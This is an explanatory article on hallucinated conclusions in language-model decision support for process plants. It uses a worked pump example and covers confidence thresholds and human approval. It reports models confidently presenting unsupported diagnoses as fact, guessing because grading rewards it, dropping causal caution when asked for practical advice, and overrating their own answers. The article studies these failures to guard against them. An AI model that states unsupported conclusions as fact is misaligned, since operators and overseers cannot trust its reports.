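# Hallucinated conclusions in industrial decision support: confidence thresholds and forced human approval

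## How language models are used to advise plant operators

Industrial decision support is software that helps the people who run a factory, refinery or power station decide what to do next. For a long time it consisted of trend charts, alarm lists and statistical models. In recent years vendors and researchers have added large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can process plant data and documents and write a diagnosis or an instruction in ordinary sentences. These models sometimes produce hallucinated conclusions, which are diagnoses, explanations or recommendations presented as fact although the available data, documents and physics do not support them. A common safeguard is to give each recommendation a confidence score and hold back the low-scoring ones until a person approves them.

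### The layers of a process plant

A process plant makes its product by heating, mixing, separating or reacting materials that flow through pipes and vessels. Sensors measure temperature, pressure, flow and level. Controllers compare each measurement with a target value, called the set point, and correct any difference by opening a valve or changing a pump's speed, which in normal operation requires no human action. Smaller plants mostly use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are rugged industrial computers that repeat one short program many times a second. Refineries and large chemical plants use a distributed control system, which connects many controllers in one network.

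Operators sit in a control room and watch the process on screens. Their software, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects the measurements, draws trends and lets them start a pump or change a set point. It also raises alarms, usually when a single measurement crosses a fixed limit. Fixed limits are predictable and easy to check, but they give operators little help in working out why a value has moved and whether it matters.

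The safety instrumented system is separate from all this. It is protective equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when a set limit is crossed. It has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, so a fault in the ordinary control system does not disable it. It does not diagnose the cause of a problem. If the pressure in a vessel reaches the trip limit, the system cuts the feed, regardless of any diagnosis from the operator or software.

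### What a language model adds

Engineers normally place the language model above the control layer, where it receives a copy of the plant's data together with manuals, procedures and past logs. It can summarise a shift's trends, name a likely cause for a deviation, and propose a maintenance job or a new setting.

Ben Yosef (2025), in *Leveraging Temporal Fusion Transformers and Domain-Specific LLMs for Real-World Industrial Sensor Forecasting*, built a system for a process facility that turns sensor data into proposed actions. A forecasting network, trained on three months of minute-by-minute readings from 31 sensors, predicts up to 12 minutes ahead whether a process value will cross its limit. The language model GPT-4.1 receives the forecast along with passages retrieved from textbooks and procedures (retrieval-augmented generation). It then writes a root-cause analysis as a discussion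 among virtual experts who repeatedly ask one another why. To propose a remedy, the system tries alternative settings on the forecasting network and selects the one that avoids the violation with the least disturbance to production. Expert reviewers found the answers better and more specific as Ben Yosef added domain knowledge, but this finding doesn't measure how many diagnoses were correct.

In March, Honeywell (2026) launched Experion Operations Assistant for control rooms that run its own distributed control system. The company says the product uses language models to analyse site-specific knowledge and live data and to warn operators of impending problems. Honeywell reports that in pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies, predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded. An earlier press release, *Honeywell and TotalEnergies Pilot AI-Assisted Control Room*,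 reported an average lead of 12 minutes across five forecast events in one unit of the Port Arthur refinery.

In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform that it says makes "recommendations and automated decisions". Its AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. The company demonstrated it at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and promised to release it commercially in the third quarter of 2026. These are Honeywell's claims about its own products, and neither launch statement includes figures on how many warnings were false, how many alarms came without a warning, or how often the advice was correct. A ten-minute warning is useful only if the prediction is usually right. Government agencies have also issued joint guidance on such systems, including *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence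 in Operational Technology* (2025) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

### A deployment in a beverage plant

A smaller deployment, at the VivaWild Beverages plant, is much better documented. *Hybrid AI and LLM-Enabled Agent-Based Real-Time Decision Support Architecture* (González-Potes, Martínez-Castro and colleagues, 2026) reports on six months of AI-assisted supervision of clean-in-place there. Food and drink plants use this procedure to clean tanks and pipes by pumping cleaning liquids through them without taking anything apart. At VivaWild, a cycle consists of a pre-rinse, an alkaline wash, an intermediate rinse, a sanitising stage and a final rinse, each with its own limits on variables such as temperature and flow.

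The team left the existing PLC programs unchanged and added a layer of separate software services, called agents, on top of them. Rule-based agents compare the sensor readings with the limits for the current stage and label the process normal, warning or critical in under 100 milliseconds. They also raise the alarms, and one of them can send an emergency stop to the PLC. That agent is not a safety instrumented system in the sense above, because it relies on the same data feed as the rest of the software.

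The language model answers operators' questions. It is the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which is small enough to run on a graphics card inside the plant. A preprocessing step computes averages and trends and turns readings into phrases such as "flow: slightly low". The model receives a short summary of these and a few sample records, but never the raw sensor stream. An operator can ask why the flow is lower than usual, or whether a temperature profile is normal for the stage, and get an answer within a few seconds. If a question has one exact answer, such as the time remaining in a stage, the software can compute it from the database without the model. The model cannot issue commands, change a recipe or override an alarm.

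The system monitored 24 complete cleaning runs, a small number for a plant that, according to the article, runs one to three cycles a day. The team chose three of these runs for close analysis: one uneventful, one with intermittent warnings, and one with sustained warnings and critical alerts. The process stayed within its limits for 100%, 75% and 0% of the alkaline wash, respectively. The sanitising stage stayed within limits throughout all three runs.

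The rule-based labels agreed with the process limits about 98% of the time in the alkaline wash, but high agreement is expected because the rules use much the same limits. In the third run, the median delay between the start of a critical episode and the alert was 35 to 36 seconds, which the team considers acceptable for slow hydraulic processes. During that run's final rinse, the label changed about ten times a minute, often enough to be a nuisance.

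The team spot-checked the language model by recomputing figures in selected answers from the logs, and found a median error below 3%. The preprint of the article (González-Potes, Martínez-Castro et al., 2025) gives examples from the third run. The assistant reported an average temperature of about 73 °C and an average flow of about 1.0 litre per second, compared with 72.96 °C and 1.00 in the logs. It reported dozens of warnings, where the logs held 66, plus two critical samples.

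The model reproduced the plant's numbers faithfully in the answers that the team checked. One of the article's sample messages combines an observation, that flow has been 10% below optimal for three cycles, with a suggestion to inspect the pump. The 3% figure covers observations like this but not the diagnosis behind the suggestion. González-Potes and colleagues leave to future work a systematic comparison of alerts with maintenance records and a count of hallucinations across operators' thousands of queries. Their conclusion that the language-model components "do not hallucinate in production operation" therefore goes well beyond the evidence. The process variables that the article lists for the run logs are flow, temperature, conductivity, pH and accumulated volume, but not pressure. Without a pressure reading, low flow is not enough to identify the pump as the cause.

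### A worked incident: low flow, high pressure

In this invented example, a centrifugal pump sends 100 cubic metres of liquid an hour through a pipeline, with a pressure of 5.0 bar at the pump's outlet (the discharge pressure). The flow then falls by 10% and the discharge pressure rises to 5.2 bar. Both values are within their alarm limits, so no alarm sounds. When the operator asks the assistant for the cause, it reports pump wear and recommends taking the pump out of service to replace the worn parts.

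The answer sounds reasonable, because worn pumps do deliver less. It is nevertheless wrong, and the pressure reading is enough to show it. Sahdev, in *Centrifugal Pumps*, explains the principle of the machine: a spinning wheel, the impeller, gives the liquid speed, and the pump converts that speed into pressure. At a fixed impeller speed, the more liquid passes through, the less pressure the pump adds. Engineers draw this relation as the pump curve. A simple version of it is

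p = p₀ − aQ²

where p is the discharge pressure, Q the flow, p₀ the pressure at zero flow, and a a constant of the pump. The pipeline has a curve of its own, because pushing more liquid through it takes more pressure:

p = pₛ + kQ²

pₛ is the pressure needed before anything flows, and k measures the resistance of the pipe. The plant runs where the two curves cross. In this example, p₀ is 6 bar, pₛ is 1 bar, and a and k have values that make the curves cross at 100 cubic metres an hour and 5.0 bar.

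A blockage downstream raises k but does not change the pump, so the operating point moves back along the pump's curve. At 90 cubic metres an hour, the pressure is then 6 − 1 × 0.9² = 5.19 bar. If wear weakens the pump and the pipeline is unchanged, the operating point moves down the pipeline's curve instead, and the pressure at the same flow is 1 + 4 × 0.9² = 4.24 bar.

| Condition | Flow (m³/h) | Discharge pressure (bar) |
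|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 100 | 5.0 |
| Worn pump | 90 | 4.2 |
| Blockage downstream | 90 | 5.2 |

Maintenance literature is consistent with the arithmetic. The trade magazine Pumps & Systems lists reduced flow as one possible cause of increased discharge pressure, since the pump then operates further back on its curve. A worn pump no longer reaches its curve, and another article in the magazine lists a damaged impeller and excessive clearance at the wear rings among the likely causes of this problem. These replaceable rings keep the gap between impeller and casing narrow; when the gap widens, liquid leaks back to the inlet side. The Hydraulic Institute's *Why Pump Pressure Lower Than Expected* (2021) also lists wrong clearances and missing wear rings as reasons for low pressure. The maintenance guide *Handy Checklist* lists several possible causes of a drop in flow, from a plugged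 suction line to a worn impeller, and advises measuring discharge pressure and suction vacuum to tell them apart.

The diagnosis assumes that the pump is running at its usual speed and inlet pressure, and that the gauge works and sits between the pump and the blockage. The Hydraulic Institute notes that a gauge placed after an obstruction reads low. The "blockage" could be a clogged filter or a half-shut valve, since both would produce the same readings. Even with these caveats, the assistant's answer is unjustified because it presents wear as a fact when the readings suggest a different cause.

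If the operator follows the advice, a crew opens a working pump and the blockage remains. The safety instrumented system does not intervene, because 5.2 bar is far from a trip limit.

### The safeguard in outline

To guard against hallucinated conclusions, the system gives each recommendation a confidence score from 0 to 1, meant to express how likely the recommendation is to be right. If the score is below a set threshold, the software forces human approval by blocking the recommendation until an authorised person accepts it. With a threshold of 0.8, a recommendation scored 0.7 waits for a person and one scored 0.9 passes.

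Plants differ in what happens to a recommendation that passes the confidence threshold. Where the software can act on the process, as Honeywell intends with Experion Cognition, the recommendation may go straight to execution. In a purely advisory system, it appears on the operator's screen without needing approval. The operator may still question it, but a busy operator may assume the advice is sound because it was not blocked. The beverage plant's assistant is purely advisory, although González-Potes and colleagues describe no confidence threshold for its answers. The "quality grade" between 0 and 1 in their records rates the cleaning process, not the model's answer.

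The attraction of the arrangement is easy to see. Expert attention is scarce, and a plant that made people approve every piece of advice would gain little from the software. A score directs their attention to the doubtful cases and leaves a named person responsible for them. The case for relying on it rests on four premises:

1. Wrong conclusions tend to get low scores.
2. The threshold is in the right place, high enough to stop most wrong recommendations and low enough that approvers can keep up.
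3. Approvers recognise errors when they see them.
4. Approvers have the time, the information and the authority to refuse.

A human approver can catch a wrong recommendation only if it reaches them and they can see the relevant data, know how to interpret it, and are free to reject the recommendation. Suppose an assistant diagnoses pump wear, and the confidence threshold is 0.8. If it scores the diagnosis at 0.9, no approver has to look at it, so the skill of the plant's engineers makes no difference. If the score is 0.7, a person must review it, but that person still needs to see the pressure trend, know what a rising pressure rules out, and be free to keep the pump running while somebody checks the pipe.

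## What a hallucinated conclusion is and how a model produces one

In the pump incident, the assistant blamed wear for the low flow, although the higher discharge pressure pointed to a blockage downstream. This is a hallucinated conclusion because the assistant presented it as fact without support from the evidence it had, or could have looked up, when it answered. An unsupported conclusion presented this way is hallucinated even if it turns out to be true.

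### Borderline cases

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification for Preventing LLM Hallucinations in Process Control* (Galitsky and Rybalov, 2026) defines a process-control hallucination more narrowly, as a diagnosis or explanation that sounds plausible but conflicts with physical constraints, sensor data or plant dynamics. The pump answer meets both definitions. The beverage plant's run logs hold no pressure reading, so an unqualified statement that the pump is causing the low flow there would not conflict with anything on record. It would still lack support, and an operator who acted on it would be guessing.

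Learning theorists sometimes use a definition of hallucination that would not work in a control room. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is a statement that belongs to the body of documents the training text comes from. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. This definition lets theorists prove theorems, but it would count "the discharge pressure is 5.2 bar this afternoon" as a hallucination because the statement appears in no training document, even though it may well be true.

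A faulty sensor produces a different kind of mistake. Zong, Jia and He (2026) point out in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* that prediction software in the field may receive biased, delayed or stale measurements that still look plausible. Suppose the discharge gauge has drifted and shows 4.2 bar when the real pressure is 5.2. An assistant that concludes "worn pump" is wrong, but the data it received do support wear, so the error comes from the sensor. The reasoning is also at fault if the prompt contains a second gauge reading 5.2 bar, or a time stamp showing that the value is an hour old. The distinction matters in practice because recalibrating a gauge does not correct bad reasoning.

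A correct guess without evidence is harder to classify. If the assistant has no pressure reading but states that the pump is worn, and the crew opens the pump and finds worn rings, the statement is still a hallucinated conclusion because nothing available supported it. It will appear as a success in the maintenance log and count as correct in calibration, which compares confidence scores with outcomes. But the same guess will be wrong when the problem is a blocked pipe.

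Sometimes the model invents the evidence itself. *Tackling LLM Hallucination with Abductive Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from outside industry, in which YandexGPT was asked to name the poet Pushkin's grandmothers and gave two women with genuine first names and patronymics but surnames found in no genealogical source. The equivalent in a plant would be a vibration reading from a pump that has no vibration sensor. Such inventions are the easiest to catch, because someone can search the historian, the database of a plant's past measurements, and see that the reading isn't there.

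A model can give the right diagnosis but invent the evidence for it. For example, an assistant might write that the line is blocked downstream because the discharge pressure has exceeded the manual's limit of 5.1 bar, when no manual contains that limit. The pump curve supports the diagnosis, but the explanation is hallucinated, and it can do harm later when the operator applies the invented limit to another situation. It is therefore sensible to judge each claim separately, since a reviewer who marks the whole answer right or wrong will miss either the invented limit or the correct diagnosis.

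An answer such as "wear is one possible cause; check the discharge pressure" is not a hallucination, because the evidence supports everything it states. A sound diagnosis may still lead to an unacceptable action, but that is a separate fault.

### Why the familiar story comes first

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and usually picks one of the likelier ones. The probabilities come from patterns in the training text. Writing about pumps often mentions reduced flow and wear together, so a question about low flow makes "wear" a probable next word. The sentences that follow build on that word.

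This procedure does not require a comparison with the pump curve. A model can make the comparison, and strong ones often do, but "the pump is worn" reads just as smoothly without it. *Tackling LLM Hallucination with Abductive Reasoning* describes the typical result as a chain of steps that are each plausible in context but do not add up to one consistent explanation. It also warns that the reasoning a model writes out is often a story composed after the fact, and that a model rarely withdraws a step once written. The last point applies more to plain step-by-step prompting than to newer models trained to reason at length, which do revise earlier steps. An operator may therefore see a long chain of whys ending in "worn impeller" that elaborates a first guess without testing it.

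### How training and grading reward a guess

When a model produces a familiar story, it could also express uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argued that ordinary training and testing discourage this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, later published a version of the argument in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their opening example is the question "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

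The first half of the argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing correct statements with an easier-looking task, which is to sort statements into valid and erroneous ones. Half of the statements in this sorting task are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

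g ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here g is the share of the model's output that is wrong, m is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the share of training text and the share of generated text that lies above the cut-off. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The factor 2 arises because an error above the cut-off makes up at least 1/|E| of what the model writes but only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting task.

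A model that cannot tell valid statements from errors must produce some errors, even if its training text contained none. This happens with arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the data. The trip setting of a particular pump is more like an obscure birthday than a capital, because it is recorded in the plant's own files and a general-purpose model has seen it at most once, and probably never.

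The birthday argument explains the invented 5.1 bar limit better than it explains the wear diagnosis, because the pump curve appears in many textbooks and follows a pattern that a model can learn. Kalai and colleagues also describe errors that occur when a model represents a problem badly. Their example is counting letters, which is hard for a model that processes text as tokens. They suspect a similar cause for invented references, since models produce them even though real publications are usually mentioned in many places. Failing to weigh a pressure reading against a diagnosis is probably the same kind of error.

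Later training is meant to remove such errors, and the second half of the argument explains why it only partly succeeds. Most benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can only help. If a wrong answer costs L points and silence costs nothing, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. Guessing then pays only when

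p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 9 raises that threshold to 90%. A plant is closer to the second case if it loses a day of production to a needless pump overhaul but only a few minutes to an unanswered question.

To see how the scoring rule affects developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues gave four models 4,326 factual questions and tested a simple remedy on each model. The model answered each question twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The net score in the table is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions.

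| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with remedy | Net score | Net score with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

The remedy removed many wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who optimizes for accuracy would leave it out. The team therefore proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question. When they did this, the remedy improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, where it picked the better of the two answers instead of declining. Without the remedy, all four models answered too often even with stated penalties of 3 and 9. They scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. Newer models have replaced all four and may do better.

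OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues are more guarded about their own remedy. They concede that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, and that a choice between right, wrong and no answer leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess". In a control room, the engineers who set up the assistant can write the penalty into its standing instructions. Abstaining would not have been the best answer in the pump incident, however, because the readings were good enough for a diagnosis and the assistant needed to use them.

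### Missing premises and ignored evidence

The conclusion "the pump is worn" depends on the premise that the discharge pressure has fallen. If the software in front of the model passes on only "flow: slightly low", the model cannot check that premise. It can ask for the pressure, or it can write the diagnosis without stating that it has assumed the pressure fell. Old data can also lead to a wrong conclusion. For example, a summary that combines the current flow with a pressure reading from before the blockage shows 90 cubic metres an hour at 5.0 bar, which suggests a faulty flow meter instead of a blockage.

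In the incident as told, though, the pressure reading was available and the answer did not account for it. *Graph of States* (2026) names four ways in which language models go wrong in diagnostic reasoning: they make up evidence, lose track of the context, fail to back out of a wrong line of thought, and stop too early. The wear diagnosis looks like a case of stopping too early, because the search ended once wear explained the low flow. Backing out is harder in diagnosis than in a puzzle, because a half-finished diagnosis gives no immediate sign that it is wrong. In the game where players must make 24 from given numbers, a player left with 7 and 9 can see at once that the attempt has failed.

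Even noticing the contrary evidence may not be enough. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen recent GPT, Grok and Gemini models to choose between designs for a computer system using a simulator with a deliberately planted flaw. The 58 problems came in pairs. In one problem of each pair, the flaw changed the simulator's numbers, but the simulator still recommended the best design; in the other, the flaw made it recommend the wrong one. Always trusting the simulator therefore scored 50%.

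With an intact simulator, all but one of the models chose almost perfectly. With the flawed one, most scored closer to what blind trust in the simulator would earn, and many that correctly identified the flaw still picked the wrong design. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 scored 66% and 67%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came close to their results with the intact simulator, so the weakness is not permanent. The team also varied what two of the models could read, and both did worse when they received the simulator's predictions as well as its code and settings, although the code already contained the flaw. Models seem to shift their answers towards a confident number. The task involved computer systems rather than pumps, but it resembles plant diagnosis because the model has all the evidence and must work out which part is decisive.

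### Asking for advice makes caution disappear

When an operator asks what to do about a falling flow rate, the wording of the request can change the answer. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, wrote six business scenarios about companies adopting AI. Each contained a statistical correlation that did not justify a causal claim, for instance because there was no control group. In 480 trials, four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Claude) received the scenarios in two forms, one inviting academic scrutiny and one asking for practical advice.

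The models held back from a causal judgement in 91.7% to 100% of trials in the academic form, depending on the model, and in 6.7% to 18.3% in the practical form. When prompts asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, one response in 200 remained cautious. Okumura then added a sentence to the conversation: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The models became cautious again in 71.4% to 100% of cases.

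The models evidently had the knowledge and left it out. Okumura attributes this to training that rewards helpful-sounding answers, which is plausible, but the experiment does not test the cause. In all six scenarios the right response was to hold back, so the trials also do not test whether adding the magic sentence to every prompt would make a model retreat from a diagnosis that the data support. The simulator experiment gives some reason for concern. When Hwang and colleagues asked for a review of each choice, the strongest models recovered some correct answers they had abandoned, but several others introduced new errors.

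### Hallucination as failed inference to the best explanation

Diagnosis works backwards from an effect to a cause. The philosopher Charles Peirce called this abduction, and it is also known as inference to the best explanation. For example, if the lawn is wet, it probably rained, because rain would make it wet. But a sprinkler would wet the lawn too, so the inference is only as good as the comparison between possible causes. *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey that also tested a range of models, judged in April 2026 that abductive reasoning in language models was still at an early stage.

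Galitsky and Rybalov treat hallucination in process control as abduction gone wrong. In their account, a model proposes an incorrect cause because premises are missing, because no good physical mechanism links cause and effect, or because there is counter-evidence. Their remedy takes the explanation out of the model's hands and tests it with formal logic, in a method known as abductive logic programming. *Tackling LLM Hallucination with Abductive Reasoning* sets out the general form. There is a set of rules P, a list A of causes that the system may assume, and a set of constraints IC that must never be broken. To explain an observation G, the program looks for a set of assumptions Δ, taken from A, such that

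- P and Δ together imply G;
- P and Δ together satisfy IC;
- P and Δ do not contradict each other.

It also prefers explanations without unnecessary assumptions. In the pump incident, G is a flow of 90 cubic metres an hour at 5.2 bar, and P contains the two curves. If we assume wear, the rules give 4.2 bar, which contradicts the reading, so wear does not explain it.

The test becomes more useful when the system also looks for competitors, a step that Galitsky and Rybalov call counter-abduction. It generates rival hypotheses and checks whether one of them defeats the model's explanation by accounting for more of the evidence or contradicting less of it. For the pump, with the curves from the worked incident, the rivals would look like this:

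| Hypothesis | Expected discharge pressure at a flow reading of 90 m³/h |
|---|---|
| Worn pump | 4.2 bar |
| Pump running too slowly | 4.2 bar |
| Plugged suction line | 4.2 bar |
| Wear and a downstream blockage together | between 4.2 and 5.2 bar |
| Flow meter reading 10% low | 5.0 bar |
| Blockage downstream | 5.2 bar |

Only the blockage matches the gauge. The table also rules out a compromise that an assistant might offer when challenged, that the pump is worn and the line is blocked as well. If the blockage were not on the list of possible causes, the program would reject every candidate and give no diagnosis, which would still be better than "worn pump".

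Another component weights evidence from operator notes and alarm logs by its role in the text. Linguists divide a passage into central statements, called nuclei, and supporting ones, called satellites, and the method gives the nuclei more weight. This may help with long, rambling logs, but it could also mislead, since an operator in a hurry may well put the decisive observation in a subordinate clause.

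Galitsky and Rybalov tested the method on their own collection of 500 process-control scenarios. The faults they discuss include restricted pumps, sticking valves, fouling (deposits that build up inside equipment) and runaway reactors. They judged the models' reasoning by whether the physical mechanism made sense, whether the evidence supported the explanation, and whether the explanation held up against alternatives. They report that abduction and counter-abduction "substantially reduce explanation-level hallucinations". The gain was clearest in cases they call "easy-but-wrong", where an attractive explanation contradicts the trends in the historian or other evidence. The pump incident is a case of this kind.

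Their abstract does not quantify the reduction, so nobody can say how many wrong diagnoses would remain. The same two people designed the method and assembled the scenarios. A written scenario is also easier to diagnose than a real plant in one respect, because its author has already decided which observations are relevant. The idea is still sound, and an engineer can apply it with pencil and paper.

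### What retrieval repairs

The usual industrial remedy for hallucination is retrieval, which adds relevant passages from manuals, maintenance records or live data to the prompt. This directly addresses the problem of obscure facts. With the pump's data sheet in the prompt, the model can use the listed pressure limit instead of making one up. Adding the current discharge pressure supplies a premise that was missing.

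OwnYourAI's *Toward Epistemic Stability*, a vendor's summary of a technical paper, describes a trial of five ways to improve a model's prompts for industrial tasks. The researchers ran each method 100 times and had another language model judge whether the result was better than an ordinary prompt's. One method added a structured description of the equipment, with component types, normal ranges, fault thresholds and the dependencies between parts. The judging model rated its results better in all 100 runs. For a fault in a heating and cooling unit, the model with raw sensor data reported only vague "valve issues". With the equipment description, it identified an expansion valve stuck closed and traced the effects through to the compressor.

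That is a real improvement, but an answer rated better in this trial was not necessarily correct. The summary's table flags a possible confound in the 100% result. One candidate is that the added data included fault thresholds and their implications, which partly give away the diagnosis. A judging model may also rate an answer higher because it is more detailed. Another of the five methods repeated the question until the answers became similar, and it sometimes settled on answers that all left out the same thing.

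In *Trustworthy-by-Design Generative AI Assistants for Industrial Troubleshooting*, presented in August 2026, Jadhav, Papadakis and Baryannis described an assistant for a maker of custom-built products. They found that fetching passages from documents was not sufficient, because troubleshooting depends on how symptoms, components, causes and procedures relate to one another, and a manual scatters these relations across sections, tables and diagrams. Their system stores the relations in a knowledge graph, a network that links, for example, a symptom to each of its possible causes. Language models extract the links from PDF files. They can introduce hallucinated or incomplete links, so experts check each one against the source document before it is stored. When a problem has several possible causes, a separate component follows the links to explore them. Jadhav and colleagues say that the graph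 does not guarantee correct answers.

Given good data, the assistant at the beverage plant repeated the plant's figures accurately, but nobody counted how many of its diagnoses were right. Good data does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. Retrieval could put the figure of 5.2 bar and a textbook page on pump curves into the prompt, and the model could still write that the pump is worn. Published industrial work also tends not to measure how often diagnoses are right. *Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* (2026), for example, sets out to demonstrate architectures in three projects.

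### Hallucination rates of current models

Published hallucination rates differ so much because evaluators use different denominators. For *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall revised in October 2026, Artificial Analysis counts only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of these that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. The lowest rate on the evaluator's page is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

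These figures do not mean that 4% or 11% of the answers are wrong. The benchmark also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Combined with its hallucination rate, this implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave no full answer to the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which corresponds to a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. The most accurate model is therefore far from having the lowest hallucination rate, much as Kalai and colleagues would predict.

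Developers' own numbers need the same care. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in its September launch announcement, then changed it to 2% later that day. OpenAI also changed the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. A difference of two percentage points is not a sound basis for choosing between two models if a correction to the measurement can move the result by that much.

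For a plant, it matters more whether a model stays faithful to the material it receives. Vectara, a company that ranks models on this, has them summarise articles and looks for statements that the article does not support. It calculates each model's hallucination rate only from the articles the model summarised. It also publishes the share of articles summarised, because a model can improve its rate by refusing difficult ones.

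None of these tests closely resembles the pump incident. The questions from Artificial Analysis cover business, the humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, health, law, and software. Plant operation is not a listed domain. The questions also test what a model remembers, whereas an operator's question usually depends on live readings. A low rate is still useful because it indicates that the model can decline to answer. The same evaluator runs another test, ITBench-AA, in which models search alerts and event logs for the root cause of failures in computer clusters. That task is much closer in form to the pump incident, although it does not involve physical relationships such as a pump curve. The beverage plant runs a small model on its own hardware, and the scores of the largest commercial systems are little guide to its performance. An engineer who needs a rate for a particular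 plant will have to measure it there, on past incidents with known causes.

### Errors in AI-written safety documents

Evidence from workplaces is thin, and some of it comes from surveys. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (October 2026) reports a survey in which the company Tradesafe asked workers and safety professionals about safety documents written with AI. It found that 36% of the workers had come across such documents with outdated requirements, vague instructions, incorrect information or missing steps, and one in five had witnessed an adverse outcome associated with such an error. Only 23% of the safety professionals said such documents receive an independent review, and 18% of the workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for the errors.

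The percentages count people who have ever encountered an error. Because one bad document can reach a whole department, they don't indicate how many documents contain errors. How far the percentages apply beyond the survey depends on how many people answered and how Tradesafe found them. The survey's categories also mix different faults. An outdated requirement may have been copied by mistake from an old source, while a false statement that no source supports is a hallucination in the strict sense.

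Missing steps are perhaps the most worrying category. In August 2026, the safety office at Michigan Tech, a US university, warned about drafts that are 80% correct, written with complete confidence, and lacking the critical 20% of controls that keep people alive, though the percentages are figurative. For example, a procedure for opening a pump might leave out closing and locking the discharge valve, yet contain no false sentence. The unsupported claim is the implied one that the listed steps are enough, and a reviewer who checks only what is written will not find it.

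## What a model's confidence score measures

A confidence threshold can hold back hallucinated conclusions only if they score lower than sound ones. Whether they do depends largely on where the score comes from.

### Six ways to produce a score

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, and software can calculate a confidence score by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Long answers would then nearly always score lower than short ones, so the software often takes the Tth root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a model produces by construction. Every other kind requires an extra question or some interpretation.

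Token probabilities depend on wording as well as facts. "The pump is worn" and "the impeller has worn down" express nearly the same diagnosis, but each gets only part of the probability. If a model reasons before answering and writes "so the cause is wear", the word "wear" is almost certain to appear in the final answer, whether or not the diagnosis is sound. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had this problem when they tried to compare token probabilities with other scores in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Many commercial services also do not provide token probabilities.

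An easier method is to prompt the model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, which works with any model. But the model generates this number the way it generates any other text, so the number need not match its token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On individual classification questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that six open-weight models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the answer as the user's before asking for the score reduced the overconfidence.

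The software can also send the model the same question several times and count the answers. Suppose that of ten answers to the operator's question about low flow, seven give wear as the cause, two give a downstream blockage and one gives a plugged suction line. The score is the share of the most common answer, so wear scores 0.7.

Entropy takes the whole spread of answers into account:

H = −Σ p(h) log p(h)

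Here p(h) is the share of answers that give diagnosis h. In the example, H is 0.80, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, and 1.10 if the three diagnoses were equally common. With free text, a program first groups answers that mean the same thing, and researchers call the resulting measure semantic entropy. High entropy means low confidence, and the value is not a probability, so engineers have to convert it before comparing it with a confidence threshold of 0.8.

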